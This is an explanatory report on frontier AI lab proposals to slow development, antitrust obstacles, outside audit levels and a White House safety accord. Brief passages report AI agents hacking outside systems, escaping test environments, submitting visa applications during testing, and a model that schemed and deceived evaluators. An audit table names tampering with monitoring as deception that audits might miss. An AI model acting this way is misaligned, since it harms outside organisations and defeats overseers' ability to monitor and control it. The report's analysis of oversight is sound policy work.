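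Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there were no limits. That reading is too harsh on a first draft, but a lab could endorse the whole proposal without changing its plans.

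Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of a limit based on perplexity. The most important is that such a limit ignores reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan compared two OpenAI models on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

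Kaplan also thought that a lab could make its perplexity look worse without making its model less capable. He thought a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He suggested also tracking how capable models are once all their training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

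Labs' figures aren't directly comparable either. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 1,400, but one company's software splits the passage into 2,000 tokens and the other's into 2,800. Their average scores per token are then 0.7 and 0.5. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total score by the number of characters instead would largely solve this.

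Outsiders were by now reviewing the labs' proposals for a slowdown. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a neutral party could easily assemble a shared test, and they worried more about cheating. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still supported the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since labs could improve a flawed standard later.

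### The antitrust obstacle

AI labs that agree to slow down together may be breaking American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

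The antitrust risk depends on how labs arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement to punish. A formal contract among labs is the riskiest option. Separate contracts with one auditor, who tests every lab's models and triggers the pauses, would be easier to defend but still risky. The commitments, checks and penalties needed to enforce a pause are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Courts may also not accept safety as a defense, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

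Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that labs needn't wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They argued that the companies had agreed to slow progress and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The public replies to Amodei on 12 September are central to their case. Courts generally want more than similar statements to prove a conspiracy, but a weak lawsuit can still make a company's lawyers cautious.

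In September the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October the administration was using that term for the request for an exemption. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect the leading labs from anyone trying to catch up. Most of the experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

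Labs may have other legal routes. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can permit cooperation on safety. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Congress could also require every lab to stop at certain thresholds, and Felstead notes that labs obeying such a law would not be conspiring. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones each lab could adopt on its own, which is probably the safest form legally but also the easiest to abandon.

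Antitrust law is an obstacle to a binding agreement between labs, but it doesn't explain why they ignored the 2023 letter. Any lab could have paused alone without an antitrust waiver, and the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, wouldn't have required labs to make an agreement with each other.

### Whether labs took up the outsiders' idea

In his essay, Amodei linked to the 2023 letter when he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then". The models of the time couldn't act as agents or deceive people in any serious way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared working with them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

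He has a point about research on models, but the letter's signatories also wanted labs to spend the pause writing shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. That proposal closely resembles the first two steps of his own plan. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. Work on those tools could have started in 2023, even without more capable models to study.

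The two proposals still differ, since the 2023 signatories wanted training above a fixed level to stop at once, whereas Amodei wants it to continue more slowly. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to METR's original safety policies and to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because all three make further progress depend on a test or safeguard. The labs have taken up much less of the 2025 statement, because OpenAI would let development continue without broad scientific agreement or public consent. Altman and Brockman do say society must decide how far AI should exceed people.

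Labs also had the idea before the letter. In February 2023, Altman wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing used for new models. The letter quoted him and added, "We agree. That point is now." So the disagreement was largely about timing, and outsiders can't claim to have introduced OpenAI to the idea. They may have kept it under discussion and worked out some of the details, but the labs' statements give little direct evidence of that.

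Anthropic seems to have first changed its position in response to evidence of faster progress, since its June statement came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The attack probably mattered more at OpenAI, judging by Altman's account, and it gave Amodei his second reason. By September, Pachocki was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

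Public pressure is harder to assess. Many Americans opposed new data centres and feared AI, but President Trump rejected the labs' calls for regulation, so the labs weren't simply giving the government what it wanted. Rivals agreed after Amodei's essay, so their agreement can't have caused it, though he would have had much less reason to propose joint limits if he had expected everyone to refuse.

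Labs can slow down without that consent, at least briefly. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic later chose on its own to delay its next model. Neither company has offered to pause alone for long enough to lose its place among the leading labs.

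## Outside audits, from research proposal to White House accord

When a lab says that it has slowed down or that its safeguards work, outsiders usually can't verify the claim. Researchers have argued since at least 2020 that independent auditors should check such claims. Labs at first accepted only short tests of particular models, on terms they largely set themselves. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers, the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for external auditors.

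### The early proposals

Some of the best evidence that outside audits can change a company's product comes from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three such products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the tests and found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. The companies may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that publicly naming a faulty product pushes its maker to fix it.

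Those auditors needed only a product that anyone could use, but that isn't enough to check a lab's security or its unreleased models. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed that a company's own staff audit a system at each stage before release. Internal auditors can see almost everything, but they depend on the company for their jobs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared outside audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that much depended on the institutions around the audits.

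Miles Brundage was working at OpenAI when he and colleagues, many of them at universities and nonprofits, made a related proposal in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). The paper recommended a task force to study how to carry out and pay for outside audits. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing.

### How much an audit can establish

In January 2026, Brundage and a large group that included staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce set out a much fuller plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to use confidential information to check a lab's safety and security claims, and to compare its practices with relevant standards.

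They also want audits to cover the whole company, because a test of one model can mislead. An auditor who tested only a lab's public chatbot might find excellent filters and miss that the lab's training servers were easy to break into. The lab might also relax a filter a week after the test, so the auditor's conclusion would no longer describe the product on sale.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost estimates are very rough.

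| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents; key staff | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff from across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
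| High | Several years | Every model, the training data and any decision they choose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident computer records; surprise inspections by several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor who spends three weeks on a limited audit might report finding no evidence that a model could help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a moderate audit, the auditor could report having repeated the lab's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The difference matters because the auditor in a limited audit accepts most of what the company says without checking it.

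Brundage and colleagues recommend limited audits for every company near the frontier, and moderate audits soon for the leading companies. They thought high assurance might become possible in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year, with heavy investment in the technology. Very high assurance is meant for cases where the parties deeply distrust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

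### Getting auditors in and labs to agree

An auditor needs a version of a model without safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be if those safeguards failed. The auditor also needs incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff to find out whether a lab follows its policy. Labs reasonably worry that this access would expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Companies in other industries handle similar risks by having outsiders work on site or on monitored devices, and by splitting sensitive material between teams. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both the lab's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not used in products.

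The plan for adoption relies heavily on commercial incentives. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and governments could require audits of the AI they buy. Both would raise the relative advantage of an audit by bringing the lab customers in return for the expense. American aviation set a precedent in 1926, when its leaders supported federal safety rules because they thought the public wouldn't otherwise trust aeroplanes enough for the business to grow.

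Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme for auditors, legal protection for those acting in good faith, and a body that can discipline those who do poor work. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

### What labs accepted first

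Labs began with much smaller audits. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let METR test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. According to OpenAI, the testers couldn't train the model further and never had the final version.

Outside evaluators often had little time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. An evaluator with so little time may miss abilities that appear only with the right prompts or better tools.

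Government institutes had more standing. In August 2024 the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their own reports. Their tests have found problems that labs fixed before release, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

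In all these arrangements the evaluators mostly designed their own tests, but the lab decided which model they saw, when they saw it and how deeply they could examine it. Labs could also influence what the evaluators published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not accepted it for its other published reports. More encouragingly, when Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often, Anthropic printed the advice in its own system card.

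Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach the level they call "limited". METR staff helped write the paper, so they were partly grading their own organisation's work, though "limited" is the lowest of the paper's four levels.

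Short tests appealed to labs for reasons that fit Rogers's account of how innovations spread. A lab could try one on a single model, learn something useful and decline to repeat it, but it would find it much harder to dismiss an auditor with the right to examine any decision.

### Pressure from Washington

An executive order in June 2026 invited labs to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release.

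On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Labs had learned that officials could take a product off the market without a new law, so they could no longer easily treat a White House request as optional.

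On 14 July, two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay calling for an American body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that its funding should "likely mostly come from industry" so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power. The essay came out a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so he can't have been responding to that. The export-control action may have influenced him, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

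His essay led to talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that began before September's alarm about AI safety, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create one, but the idea stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

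In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027.

### FINRA and the labs' version of it

The model for Hassabis and the labs is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Its members fund it, but federal law gives it most of its power.

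Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline FINRA itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body with that much public power probably needs government supervision.

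The planned authority would have similar tasks. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026) reports that the authority would also turn labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to the Commerce Department's centre, which some members think has too few resources.

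But the plan has no equivalent of the SEC, no law requiring labs to join and no stated penalties. A broker must obey FINRA or leave the industry, but a lab that failed a test a week before a major launch could leave the authority and launch anyway. It would lose only whatever its membership was worth to customers.

Federal supervision also has a legal benefit that the labs would lack. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's authority over FINRA's predecessor protected some of that organization's restrictions from antitrust law. A private group of rivals has no such protection if its safety standards delay products, so the antitrust problem with a joint slowdown is relevant here too.

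The labs could start with a weak body and ask Congress to strengthen it later. Brokers, by contrast, formed FINRA's predecessor in 1939, the year after Congress passed a law providing for supervised associations. Even with that legal backing, FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and release frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI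 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What the accord calls for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
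| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure problems get fixed | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The board committee could prove as important as the auditor. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Those executives might also dismiss an auditor who reported only to them. Independent directors would be more likely to listen, provided they understand the subject and are willing to overrule management.

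A lab can meet the deadline for the auditor just by signing a contract, and no date requires the auditor to finish anything. The December commitments also don't specify how deep the audit must go. A lab could hire a firm for a few weeks of testing, which would be a limited audit at best. That would poorly serve the accord's purpose, because deciding whether controls work means comparing what staff do with what the documents say, and Brundage and colleagues think only a moderate audit can do that.

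Auditors also need standards to judge companies by. Each company is to have its own minimum internal standards by the end of January, so an auditor could truthfully report that a lab meets a standard too weak to matter. Responsible Care's outside certifiers may have had this problem. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the new authority could eventually supply them.

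### Government, rivals or research

Meta and Nvidia provide the clearest evidence that the government mattered. Their chief executives had opposed a regulator with federal involvement, and Meta is expected to be outside the Standards Authority's first round of evaluations. Yet both signed when the president invited them. The companies had also gone two months without any dates until they met the task force, which suggests the same thing. Similarly, a deadline organised by governments produced a cluster of safety policies before the Paris summit.

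But the administration was pressing labs to make a promise while resisting rules that would hold them to it. Vice President JD Vance welcomed the chance to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The lack of enforcement helps explain why six companies with such different views could all sign. A company that opposes regulation gives up little by promising to hire an auditor of its choice when there is no penalty for ignoring the findings.

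Pressure from the White House explains less about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were already discussing common standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had also already promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which goes further than anything the White House asked for. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require labs to embed outside evaluators. Agreement between rivals probably did more than White House pressure to deepen these labs' commitments, while the government brought in companies that the labs hadn't persuaded.

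Everyone had a reason to act because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments. The accord specifically mentions models hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways. The task force's first action after the signing followed another such case, in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

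Outside research is harder to credit with the decision. The accord's four layers include none of the January paper's distinctive features, such as levels of assurance or conclusions that expire when a model changes. They look more like bank risk management, with separate roles for the staff who run controls, the staff who check them, auditors and the board. Jonas Schuett had proposed a similar arrangement for AI labs in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), but a corporate lawyer could have suggested it without knowing the paper.

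Researchers did more to make it possible to keep the promise. By the time labs needed evaluators, METR, Apollo and Transluce had spent years building tests and learning how to work with confidential material. Outsiders may also shape what the new authority requires. 李 reports that Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano are among the candidates to be its scientific adviser, though the working group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

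### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that nobody can make a lab act on an auditor's findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common ways of measuring safety, a duty to fix problems and a way to tell outsiders when a lab fails. The nuclear industry's inspectors had most of this because a regulator that could close a plant backed them.

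Amodei answers that the accord is only "a start", and its text allows for later laws. Labs may already face some legal risk. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A lab would run a real risk of such action if it advertised a clean audit after failing one, but much less if it kept a bad report private and released its model. So although the accord doesn't mention penalties, publishing at least a summary of each audit matters more than it might seem to.

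A second problem is that each lab will choose and pay its own auditor. If a firm earns equal fees from three of the six signatories, losing one would cost it a third of its income. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had similar reasons not to upset a valuable client. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from labs for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see anything confidential.

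Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing financial ties, standardising contracts so that labs can't shop for a lenient auditor, and limiting how quickly people can move between labs and auditing firms. For high assurance, they would require someone other than the audited lab to pay. Hassabis's industry-funded body could help if labs paid into a common pool and the body assigned the auditors. No lab could then punish an auditor by ending its contract, though the labs together could still cut the body's funding.

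Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025. Rivals have the skills to do such testing and little reason to be lenient, but they also have reason to exaggerate each other's faults or learn each other's secrets, so their findings would be most useful if someone neutral could check them.

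Smaller companies have a different fear. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to letting those labs decide who writes them. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that the authority could make it hard for competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set standards. Even a limited audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, would be a serious expense for a start-up, though a minor one for Google.

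The usual reply is that only companies with the most capable models would need an audit. That protects small firms, but it gives considerable power to whoever defines "most capable", and the authority plans to write that definition itself. A narrow definition could exempt Meta and the leading open-model developers while their models become dangerous, while under a broad one, three large companies will set conditions for their competitors. FINRA's founders faced a similar conflict of interest, and Congress dealt with it by giving the SEC the final say.
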